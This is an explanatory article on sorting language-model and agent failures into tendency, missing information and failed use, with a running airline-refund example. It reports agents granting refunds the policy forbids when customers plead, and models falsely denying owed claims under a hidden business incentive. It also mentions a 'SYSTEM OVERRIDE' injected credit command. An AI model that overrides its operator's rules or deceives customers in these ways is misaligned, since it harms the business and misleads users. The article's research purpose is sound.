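# Failures of tendency and failures of information in language models, and which of them steering, prompting, editing and fine-tuning can repair

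## Failures of tendency, of information and of use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Companies use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, as agents, which take actions over several steps using software tools such as a booking database. Different causes can produce wrong answers or actions that look the same from outside. The model may lack a fact or hold a false one. It may have the facts but also a tendency that overrides them, such as flattering or guessing. Or it may have the facts and no such tendency, but still fail to put them together. Engineers can rewrite a model's instructions, alter its internal state, edit a stored fact or train it further, and which of these is worth trying depends on the cause.

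### One refund, four causes

Suppose an airline refunds basic economy tickets only within 24 hours of purchase. A customer who bought one three days ago, without insurance, has changed plans and wants a refund. The airline's customer-service agent pays it anyway. This error could have at least four different causes.

1. The refund policy is missing from the agent's context, which is all the text the model has at run time: instructions, documents, results from tools.
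2. The context contains last year's policy, which allowed refunds for seven days.
3. The context contains the current policy, and the agent writes, correctly, that the ticket is outside the window. The customer pleads. The agent pays.
4. The policy is current and the customer asks once, without pressure. The agent writes down the fare type, the purchase date and the 24-hour limit, all correctly, and then pays.

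The airline's records look identical in every version. We can sort the versions by asking what would have to change for the refund to stop, with everything else held fixed.

In versions one and two, the same model refuses the same customer once the current policy is in the context. This is an informational failure, which occurs because a needed fact is absent or false and goes away when the right fact is supplied.

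In version three the facts are already there, and repeating them changes nothing. What would have to change is the agent's inclination to give way to a pleading customer. A dispositional failure is one that persists when the needed facts are available, because a tendency selects the wrong response. A tendency, or disposition, here means a stable inclination to respond in a certain way across many inputs, so a single refund is weak evidence of one. (On one view a tendency is itself a kind of belief, which would blur this line.)

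Version four is a failure of use. The model has the facts it needs and shows no contrary tendency, but it does not combine the facts into the right response. A repair would have to change the step from "bought three days ago" and "24 hours" to "refuse".

This last definition is the weakest of the three, because it works partly by exclusion. Someone who looks harder may find a tendency, such as an inclination to run whichever tool the customer mentions, and version four would then be a dispositional failure. The definition also depends on what counts as a needed fact. Suppose an engineer adds the line "this ticket is not refundable" to the context and the refund stops. It seems better not to count that line as missing information, because it follows from facts the agent had already written down, and the engineer has combined them for the model. "Needed facts" are the premises from which a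 competent reader could reach the right action.

### The same failures in test airlines

Researchers have built simulated airlines in which all of this can happen. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a written airline policy in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), has a second language model play the customer, and compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome. The policy in a successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), explicitly requires the agent to deny requests that violate it.

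Yao and colleagues also ran the comparison that version one calls for. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 33.2% of the airline tasks with the policy in the prompt and 10.8% without it, a difference of about 22 points. A missing policy cannot explain the two-thirds of tasks that GPT-4o failed with the policy in the prompt. The weaker GPT-3.5 completed 10.8% with the policy and 9.6% without it, so including the rules removed almost none of its failures. This is the right comparison to run, although both models are long out of date.

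The best recent evidence for version three comes from *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026). An AI builder reads more than 10,000 documents from a fictional airline and constructs a support agent, which then handles test tickets. On some tickets, an ineligible caller politely asks the agent to skip the usual steps, for instance to waive a 72-hour cancellation rule. Roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when the agent contained the governing rule. The same agents could refuse a payout, since none ever paid on a ticket with an embedded "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" command to issue a $500 credit.

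An agent can keep to its rule when a customer pleads. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes a conversation in which a customer with a non-refundable basic economy booking asks for a 10% refund, then asks for a voucher, then loses patience. The agent repeats the policy each time. Two agents with the same rule and a similar customer can act differently, which is a reason to think the cause is in the agent.

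The nine-in-ten figure alone does not distinguish version three from version four, because an agent that pays a pleading caller might have paid a calm one too. To distinguish them, a tester has to hold the information fixed and vary only the pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for the opposite of the refund case, in which the customer is owed something and the company would rather not pay. The model first answers a neutral question about what the policy and the customer's record entitle the customer to, and the main results include only the cases it gets right. The same model then serves the customer with a private business incentive to deny the claim and, as a control, without one. The rate of false denials under the incentive varied widely across eighteen models. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026)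 takes a related approach, varying simulated customers' emotion, politeness, urgency and trust while keeping the task and the conditions for success the same.

Failures of use are harder to isolate, but reading transcripts can reveal them. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed GPT-4o conversations from a simulated shop and attributed a quarter of the failures to wrong decisions. In one, a customer wanted to exchange two items. Under the policy in the prompt, the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must collect all the items first. The agent exchanged one item immediately, and the other could no longer be exchanged. The rule was in the context, and the customer had authorised the single exchange but had not pushed for a shortcut. In the benchmark of Devanathan and colleagues, agents failed four in ten airline tickets even when they had every rule they needed. That figure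 is an upper bound on failures of use, since it also includes cases where the agent gave way under pressure or never asked the customer for a decisive detail.

### Absent or false, in the weights or in the context

Informational failures differ in two further ways, and both matter for repair.

In a failure of information, the fact may be missing or false. If it is missing, a well-behaved agent can abstain by saying that it does not know, asking, or passing the customer to a person. A false fact is harder to notice. In version two, the agent has an outdated policy that covers the ticket, and nothing in the conversation signals that the policy is wrong. Adding the current policy may not be enough, because the old one is still there.

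In practice the two overlap. Devanathan and colleagues deleted from one fictional company's documents the clause naming the team responsible for a certain kind of request. With the clause gone, the correct action was to leave the field alone or hand the ticket to a human. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They filled the gap with a falsehood, sending the requests to a team named only in a retired note. This failure is informational because restoring the clause would have fixed it, but a stronger tendency to abstain would also have prevented it. The same is true of version one. A failure counts as informational if the right fact would have fixed it, even if something else would have too.

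Agents can also hold outdated rules alongside current ones. On airline tickets where the agent held every needed rule, the success rate fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once the agent also held six or more outdated versions. Success fell less when agents held only a few. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents holding three or four old versions passed all fourteen attempts. These are correlations, and Devanathan and colleagues note that their measure shows which outdated rules an agent held but cannot show that one of them caused a particular wrong action.

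The other difference is where the information is. A model can draw on its context and on its weights, the numbers that training has set and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Training on large amounts of text leaves many facts in the weights, including roughly how shops and airlines behave, so a rule missing from the context may still be in the weights. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from their simulated shop, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. They attributed the small drop to the shop rules being close to common sense. The airline rules, with baggage allowances that depend on membership tier and cabin, were arbitrary enough that the model could not reconstruct them. Devanathan and colleagues gave their airline company-specific thresholds and deadlines so that no agent could rely on general knowledge of airlines.

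A fact can be missing or false in a model's context or in its weights. If the context contains an out-of-date policy, someone can replace the document it came from. An out-of-date policy in the weights is present in every conversation, even when the context never mentions it. The context and the weights can also conflict, so a correct fact in one doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### An older distinction in alignment theory

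The distinction between motive and knowledge predates language-model agents. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He meant this to describe A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect because it does not know enough about the world. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant, but would not make it more aligned in his sense.

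Under Christiano's distinction, an aligned agent with bad information could produce versions one and two of the refund case. An aligned agent might also produce version four, since failing to put facts together is a matter of ability. The distinction therefore groups failures of information with failures of use, but anyone repairing the model has to separate them, because more facts will help only with failures of information. Version three is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that the agent is doing what the customer wants but not what the airline wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accommodates this by defining a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society, depending on the context.

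Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI system. He thought it a mistake to assume that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making that the thing humans aim at. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the narrower name "intent alignment" for the same idea. Unlike an intention, a disposition as defined above is only a pattern in what the system does across many inputs, so one can establish it without settling whether the system wants anything.

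*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a similar distinction but classifies some false beliefs differently. It calls a harmful output misalignment if the reason for it lies in the system and its training, and a mistake if the reason lies in the surroundings. If an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the output is a mistake. Versions one and two are also mistakes under this definition. But the paper counts flawed beliefs inside the model as internal reasons, so a false belief stored in the weights can be misalignment. One of its examples is a trading system whose training selected for an honest belief that its fraud was legitimate. The definitions used here make such a belief an informational failure. The paper's distinction is useful for deciding who or what is responsible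 for a harm. For choosing a repair, it is more useful to group false beliefs with missing ones, wherever they are stored.

### Why the definitions leave out the repair

The three definitions deliberately leave out methods of repair, so that claims about which method fixes which failure can be tested. A steering vector, roughly a fixed change added to a model's internal state, is often described as a tool for tendencies. If "dispositional" meant "what steering fixes", the claim that steering fixes only dispositional failures would be true by definition. Any case of missing information that steering fixed would be reclassified as dispositional, so no experiment could count against the claim.

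*Control vectors as dispositional traits* (Gianluca Calcagni, 2024) introduced the phrase "dispositional traits" for the abstract concepts that steering had been shown to control, and acknowledged that this abused a psychological term. The phrase is harmless as a nickname, but using it as a definition would settle in advance which failures steering can repair.

A more careful example is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, which tried to make Christiano's idea measurable. It counts a model as misaligned if the model produces something the user does not want, although it could produce what the user does want and can tell which of the two is wanted. One sufficient sign that the model has an ability is that prompting, a small amount of further training or "model surgery" brings it out. In a sensible test, Codex wrote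 worse code after being shown three solved problems with subtle bugs than after three without bugs, so it could evidently do better. But this definition can't be used as evidence that prompts and light training cure misalignment, because their success is part of what makes a failure count as misalignment. Another sign of capability listed in the paper, success on a different task that requires the same ability, avoids this problem.

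A failure of information "goes away when the right fact is in place". Someone has to put the fact there, but the definition doesn't specify how. The current refund policy could reach the model through its instructions, a document search, a change to its weights or further training. It remains open which of these methods work, what drawbacks they have, and whether any of them can change a tendency.

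Under these definitions, a change that only hides the symptom does not count as a repair. Steering the agent in version one, which has never seen the policy, towards refusing requests in general would stop it from refunding the three-day-old ticket. But it might also refuse a customer who bought a ticket two hours ago and is owed a refund. The failure is still one of information, because the agent still lacks the time limit.

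### Inside the model, and four ways to change it

A language model turns its context into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. Each layer of the model transforms these lists and passes them to the next, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next piece of text. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which differ for every context. The weights are the numbers the layers use to transform the lists, and they don't change while the model runs.

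Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the basic step inside a layer as

h′ = Wh + b

where h is the list of activations coming in, W is a table of weights that multiplies it, b is a fixed list added to the result (the bias), and h′ is what comes out. Real layers have further operations between such steps, but this one is enough to show where each intervention acts.

A prompt is text that someone adds or rewrites in the context, such as a policy, a role or a warning about pleading customers. It changes the activations h but leaves W and b the same. Its effect lasts as long as the text stays in the context.

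A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an engineer adds to the activations at run time. To make one, the engineer runs the model on paired examples of the wanted behaviour and its opposite, records the activations at a chosen layer, and takes the average difference between the two sets. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which named the contrast between dispositions and facts for steering, used this method. With v for the vector and m for its strength, the step becomes h′ = Wh + b + mv. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity of this kind, tied to character traits.

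A knowledge edit changes a model's weights to replace one stored fact, such as the length of the refund window. The editor looks for a small table of weight changes, ΔW, that alters the output when the activations represent the subject of that fact and barely changes it otherwise. The model then uses the new weights in every later conversation.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, through further training. The engineer chooses examples of good responses, or a reward for them, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make such responses more likely. The engineer doesn't pick out a single fact or direction by hand. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, a common variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps W frozen and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 16 million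 entries, A and B together have 64,000 at rank 8, and a steering vector has 4,000.

A change to the weights adds ΔW·h to the layer's output. Because this depends on h, it can be large for one customer's ticket and close to zero for another's. A steering vector at a fixed strength adds the same mv whether the customer bought the ticket three days ago or two hours ago, so mv contains no information about the ticket. Its effect on the final text can still vary, because later layers may respond differently to it.

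## Testing whether a model knows the answer it got wrong

You can rarely tell from a single wrong answer whether a model has the fact. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when the question followed a few solved trivia questions. When the prompt began by asking for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses, it answered "Arctic fox". Someone who saw only the second answer might edit the fact into the weights, although the model could already produce it.

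### Asking six times, then changing the prompt

The example is from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which sorts wrong answers with a two-stage test. The factual questions come from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They are closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from its weights, without a document to consult. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B.

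In the first stage, the model is given three solved examples and then answers each question six times. One answer is greedy, meaning the model picks the most probable piece of text at every step. The other five are sampled at random, at a setting that favours probable answers. A question counts as known if the reference answer appears in all six, and as unknown if it appears in none. About two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA were known, and about a third in Natural Questions.

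The second stage takes only the known questions and asks them again under a different prompt. A wrong answer now is an error despite knowledge. There were four kinds of prompt:

- Truthful: an instruction to be accurate, in ten wordings.
- Persona: a request for help in the voice of some character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- Alice-Bob: a story, with spelling mistakes, in which the weaker of two students answers a hard test and needs only half marks.
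- Snowballing: three solved examples with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

To check that the labels were meaningful, Simhi and colleagues took 500 errors of each type and added one sentence before the prompt, asking for answers "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". The sentence contains no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the answer. The ranges below cover the three models and both question sets.

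| Prompt | Known answers lost | Errors on known facts repaired | Errors on unknown facts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4–12% | 17–34% | about 2% |
| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Alice-Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

The difference between the last two columns is large and holds in every row. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few repairs of unknown facts to wrong labels.

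### How much the labels prove

The result partly follows from how the questions were chosen. Each error on a known fact involves a question that the model answered correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, while each error on an unknown fact persisted through six attempts. A third prompt was therefore likely to correct more of the errors on known facts, whatever it contained. The repair sentence is also almost the same as the Truthful prompts, under which the model had missed 4 to 12% of known answers. Putting a second request for accuracy before the first recovered 17 to 34% of those. Some of this recovery probably came simply from changing the prompt, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a good control.

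A second wording of the repair sentence fixed fewer errors, 8 to 26% of those on known facts and 1 to 3% of those on unknown facts. For Mistral under Snowballing, the repair rate fell from 51% to less than 20%. Both wordings repaired errors on known facts more often than errors on unknown facts, but the repair rates depended on the wording.

It is similarly unclear whether the instruction to be accurate caused the losses, because the Truthful prompts also contained only one solved example, where the first stage had three. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added ten ordinary prompts of the sort a user or engineer might write. Under these, models lost 4 to 11% of known answers. Under the Alice-Bob story, which almost invites the model to do badly, losses were only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points higher than under the ordinary prompts on the same model and questions. Most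 of the errors under the milder prompts therefore look like unstable recall, which is a failure of use, rather than the result of a tendency. Snowballing does suggest an inclination to continue the pattern, since Gemma lost 16% of its known TriviaQA answers after wrong examples and about 4% under ordinary prompts.

The analysis also drops the roughly 5% of questions that the model answered correctly on some draws and incorrectly on others. This group is small partly because the answers were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely answers. For a single-token answer, this setting squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. An answer with an 80% chance against a single rival then gets 94%, and the chance that five draws are all right rises from 33% to 74%. The test therefore counts many shaky facts as known. When Simhi and colleagues varied the temperature, the number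 of draws and the solved examples on 1,000 questions, the labels still agreed 92 to 94% of the time on average, but agreement dropped to about 80% when they removed the solved examples.

The "unknown" category also mixes different kinds of error. When asked for Manchester United's longest-serving captain, Gemma answered Roy Keane, but the reference answer was Bryan Robson. Gemma may have learned a false fact or may have been guessing, and the error is labeled "unknown" in both cases. A model's confidence doesn't settle whether it knows the right answer. In *HACK*, between 9 and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty.

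*HACK* checked the labels a second way, using a steering vector instead of a prompt. The vector corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known facts and 5 to 7% of those on unknown facts. Simhi and colleagues reason that steering can succeed only where the model already has the knowledge. That may be right, but the check depends on that assumption, so the result can't also be evidence for it.

### Larger models: stored but not recalled

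All of these models are small and date from 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested separately whether a model stores a fact and whether the model knows it.

The test for whether a fact is encoded gives the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and has it either finish the sentence or answer a question. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on either task, out of eight attempts. The fact counts as known if the model meets the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, without the Wikipedia text. Two of these ask in the direction of the original sentence (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk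 club?).

The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from little-read pages, compared with 85% from popular ones. The models also did worse on reverse questions, but they did about as well in either direction when they could choose from a list.

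A six-answer test could easily classify a fact as unknown when the model can complete it in its original setting but cannot give it in answer to a plain question. Writing the answer into the context would repair this error. But the model had already encoded the fact, so the error is a failure of use under the definitions used here, and easier repairs may work. One is to let the model write out some reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models trained to reason had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. That difference is also the best evidence that the Wikipedia text doesn't simply help the model guess.

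Somewhat surprisingly, reasoning helps even with questions like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which have no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning on single-step questions brings out answers that were otherwise effectively unreachable. However, when a model makes up a false statement while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. Even models trained to reason may need prompting. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that they do not do their best reasoning for recall by default. A test for missing knowledge should therefore include attempts with reasoning.

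If a question depends on two facts, a tester can ask about each one separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) does this for questions that require choosing between two scientists. One extra question tests the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and another tests the fact that fits the right one. A version of Anthropic's Claude answered both extra questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors, while ignorance of both facts could explain at most 5.5%. More facts would not have helped with most of the errors, though the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether a tendency, such as a preference for the more familiar name, contributed to them.

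### The same error in the user's turn and in the model's

Another test, from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), doesn't require sorting facts into known and unknown. It gives the model a question with a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, in two versions with identical wording. In one, the wrong answer is at the end of the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, it is at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues as if it had written the error itself. If the model reaches the right answer only when the error is in the user's message, it does not lack the knowledge.

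Let a_u be the share of questions on which the model ends at the right answer after an error in the user's turn, and a_m the share after the same error in its own turn. The measure, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − a_m / a_u

A model's blind spot is 1 − a_m/a_u, where a_m is the share of errors it recovers from in its own turn and a_u is the share it recovers from in the user's turn (the blind spot is zero if a_u is zero). On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's turn and 1.9% of those in its own. Its blind spot there is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 0.97.

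The problems came in three sets: 286 trivial ones like the sum above, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder ones with real mistakes from model-written solutions. Across fourteen open models not trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. After a trivial error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout recovered 98% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered 0.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41%.

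This is a dispositional failure as defined here, because the knowledge is available to the model but, across many inputs, its tendency to continue from its own text leads it to the wrong answer. Tsui traces this tendency to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the median response contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170 such words.

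Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that include corrections cut it by 76%. Most of that 76% is real, but some of it comes from a smaller denominator, because the fine-tuned model also got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three problem sets. On school mathematics, recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 2% to 36%. A steering vector built from the difference between placing the error in the user's turn and in the model's own turn raised recovery to 31% at best. Models already trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

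The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in use. Tsui also took errors that several 7–8B models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models then corrected 4.3 to 10.8% of them, which is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to fix. The test doesn't show whether they could have fixed the rest, because a model that leaves an error uncorrected both as its own and as a user's may lack the knowledge or may fail to use it in both cases.

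### Answers that repeated sampling misses

If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, six attempts all miss it 94% of the time. When p is 0.01%, even a thousand attempts all miss it about 90% of the time. The model might still recognize such an answer as right if someone else proposed it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowing by ranking. For one question, pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and give each answer a score S using the model. The degree of knowledge is

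K = (number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

and K = 1 is full knowledge. The score can come from the model's output, for example the probability it gives to the answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher K than every score based on output, the model has hidden knowledge.

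They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, again with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

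The paper's worked example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The two correct answers and four wrong ones can be paired in eight ways. Ranking the answers by their probability put the correct one first in three pairs, ranking them by the true-or-false question did so in five, and ranking them by the probe did so in all eight. By this measure Gemma has full knowledge of the answer, even though the probe rated both correct answers as more likely wrong than right, giving "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct and "Volvo" 0.08.

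A probe can also appear to detect knowledge when it is detecting something else. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the usual set-up, where a model writes an answer and a probe judges it, ten simple features of the visible text do at least as well as the probe. Crude automatic marking can also create a false signal. These problems are less of a threat to *Inside-Out*, which compares many candidate answers to the same question and marks them with a language model, but they are a good reason to run a text-only comparison. The same paper also describes a case where the probe beats the model's output and the statement's text alone can't explain the advantage. The model judges statements about where an ant ends up on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, both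 were close to chance.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a less mysterious explanation of hidden knowledge, that a model may recall a fact in some contexts but not others, and the right prompt could bring it out. If so, the fact seems hidden only because the prompts tried so far haven't elicited it. Steering experiments are needed to test whether a probe's reading can help get the model to give the correct answer.

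The most useful standard for choosing a repair seems to be whether any prompt that leaves out the answer can get the model to give it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses roughly this standard, counting a fact as accessible if some equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right response with no added hints. With enough phrasings, however, a guess will eventually be right. Calderon and colleagues guard against this when they test whether a fact is encoded, by using facts that are hard to guess and requiring a majority of repeated answers to one prompt to be right. To count a fact as known, they require success on every phrasing. That measures how reliable the model is, which matters to users, but it would hide many errors that a better prompt could fix.

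Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks a fact, however many are tried, so a tester who needs a clean comparison group can write questions whose answers the model cannot have. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) includes questions about invented entities, events after the model's training data ends, and values missing from a document in the context. The only correct response to a question about an invented entity is to abstain, so these questions measure the tendency to guess. Questions about later events do have correct answers, so they can be used to check the kind of repair that Simhi and colleagues tried. If asking the model to be factual makes it answer more of these questions correctly, the added correct answers are lucky guesses.

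## Testing whether an agent misread its situation or chose badly

The questions in the last section have answers that don't change from day to day. Most of what an agent needs to know is in its context and changes with every step, such as whether the last tool call succeeded, which booking is open, and what the customer has agreed to. An agent that acts wrongly may have misread this situation, or read it correctly and chosen badly.

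### Splitting the cost of a wrong action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into a calculation in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Suppose an agent thinks it is in situation A with probability 0.6 and in situation B with probability 0.4. Going left is worth 1 in A, going right is worth 1 in B, and the wrong turn is worth 0 in either. The agent goes right, even though its own beliefs give going left an expected value of 0.6 and going right only 0.4.

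| Choice | Worth in A (probability 0.6) | Worth in B (probability 0.4) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Learn the situation, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The agent's expected regret is the value in the last row minus the expected value of what it did, 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Given its uncertainty, the best it could do was go left, for an expected reward of 0.6. It would still have lost 0.4, which is the value of perfect information, the amount it would gain by learning the situation before choosing. The other 0.2 is the belief-action gap, which the agent lost by going right when its own belief favoured left.

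In general, let v(s, a) be the worth of action a in situation s, and let E be the average over the agent's belief about s. If the agent takes action a, and a′ stands for any action it could have taken, then

expected regret = E[max v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

belief-action gap = max E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

value of perfect information = E[max v(s, a′)] − max E[v(s, a′)]

The last two add up to the first, because the term max E[v(s, a′)] cancels.

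All three quantities rely on the agent's own belief, so they miss mistakes caused by a confident false belief. If the agent is certain of A when the truth is B, and goes left, all three are zero. An agent that follows an outdated refund policy would look faultless for the same reason. A tester therefore also has to compare the agent's belief with the real situation.

### Measuring the gap in a maze

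Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, with the whole maze in its context at every step. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. The researchers used probes on its activations to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated what it valued using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values that would make an agent's choices likely. They did all this twice, once for moves the model had to give immediately and once for moves it gave after reasoning.

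| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs were less precise. On states the position probe had not seen in training, it picked the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Reasoning may have improved the model's choices without improving its beliefs about the maze, or the position may simply have become harder to decode. The rise in the value of information is therefore weak evidence that the model was less sure where it was.

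The bigger problem is that the values are fitted to the same behaviour they are used to judge. Suppose the agent in the worked example habitually goes right. The method may treat this habit as a preference and assign going right a worth of 2 in B. Going right then has an expected worth of 0.8, more than the 0.6 for going left, so the gap disappears. The regret is still 0.6, but all of it now counts as value of information, which makes the agent look merely uninformed.

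The fitted values also describe this agent poorly. They predict 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, against 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may come from wrong values, and some of its fall from the better fit after reasoning. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gaps of 0.467 and 0.268 aren't strictly in the same unit. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, but that comparison uses the same fitted values.

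Direct questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on the values. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. For 46 decisions, the researchers repeatedly stopped the model during its reasoning, made it name a move, and asked six questions about its current state. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed right. But the researchers asked the questions in separate runs, so the model may have worked out an answer that it did not use when choosing.

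The same study tried two ways of changing the model's move. The first added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. This switched the choice in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it gave at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The second method edited the activations over the last twelve tokens of reasoning. A steering vector produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random vector of the same size. Replacing all those activations with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

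This comparison favors the added sentence, because that sentence names the move it is supposed to produce. The activation edits also covered only some layers and directions. Still, a probe could read how settled the decision was from those same activations, so being able to read a property from activations doesn't mean that editing them will control it.

### Known payoffs and misread mazes

In a game, the rules state the value of each outcome, so nobody has to infer it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated two-move games against an opponent that chose each move with a fixed probability. They gave each model the payoffs and all past moves in a prompt and asked only for the letter of its next move. They used a probe to read the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy from its activations, then calculated the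 best reply to that estimate. In about 95% of games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play.

The probe may have computed part of the estimate itself rather than reading it from the model. The opponent's strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which it played each move, and a simple predictor given only the raw history did nearly as well as the probe. But the researchers found the same pattern when they asked the model to state its estimate in words and computed the best reply to that estimate, so the evidence of a gap is stronger here than in the maze result. Part of the shortfall came from a preference for one of the two action letters, which is a tendency. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded estimate into the prompt, the models' moves changed considerably, but their payoffs did not reliably improve.

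Misreading can also explain many bad moves. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran gpt-oss-20b through mazes from 7 to 15 cells wide and decoded a map of each maze from its activations. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent often misread the maze but chose sensibly given that reading.

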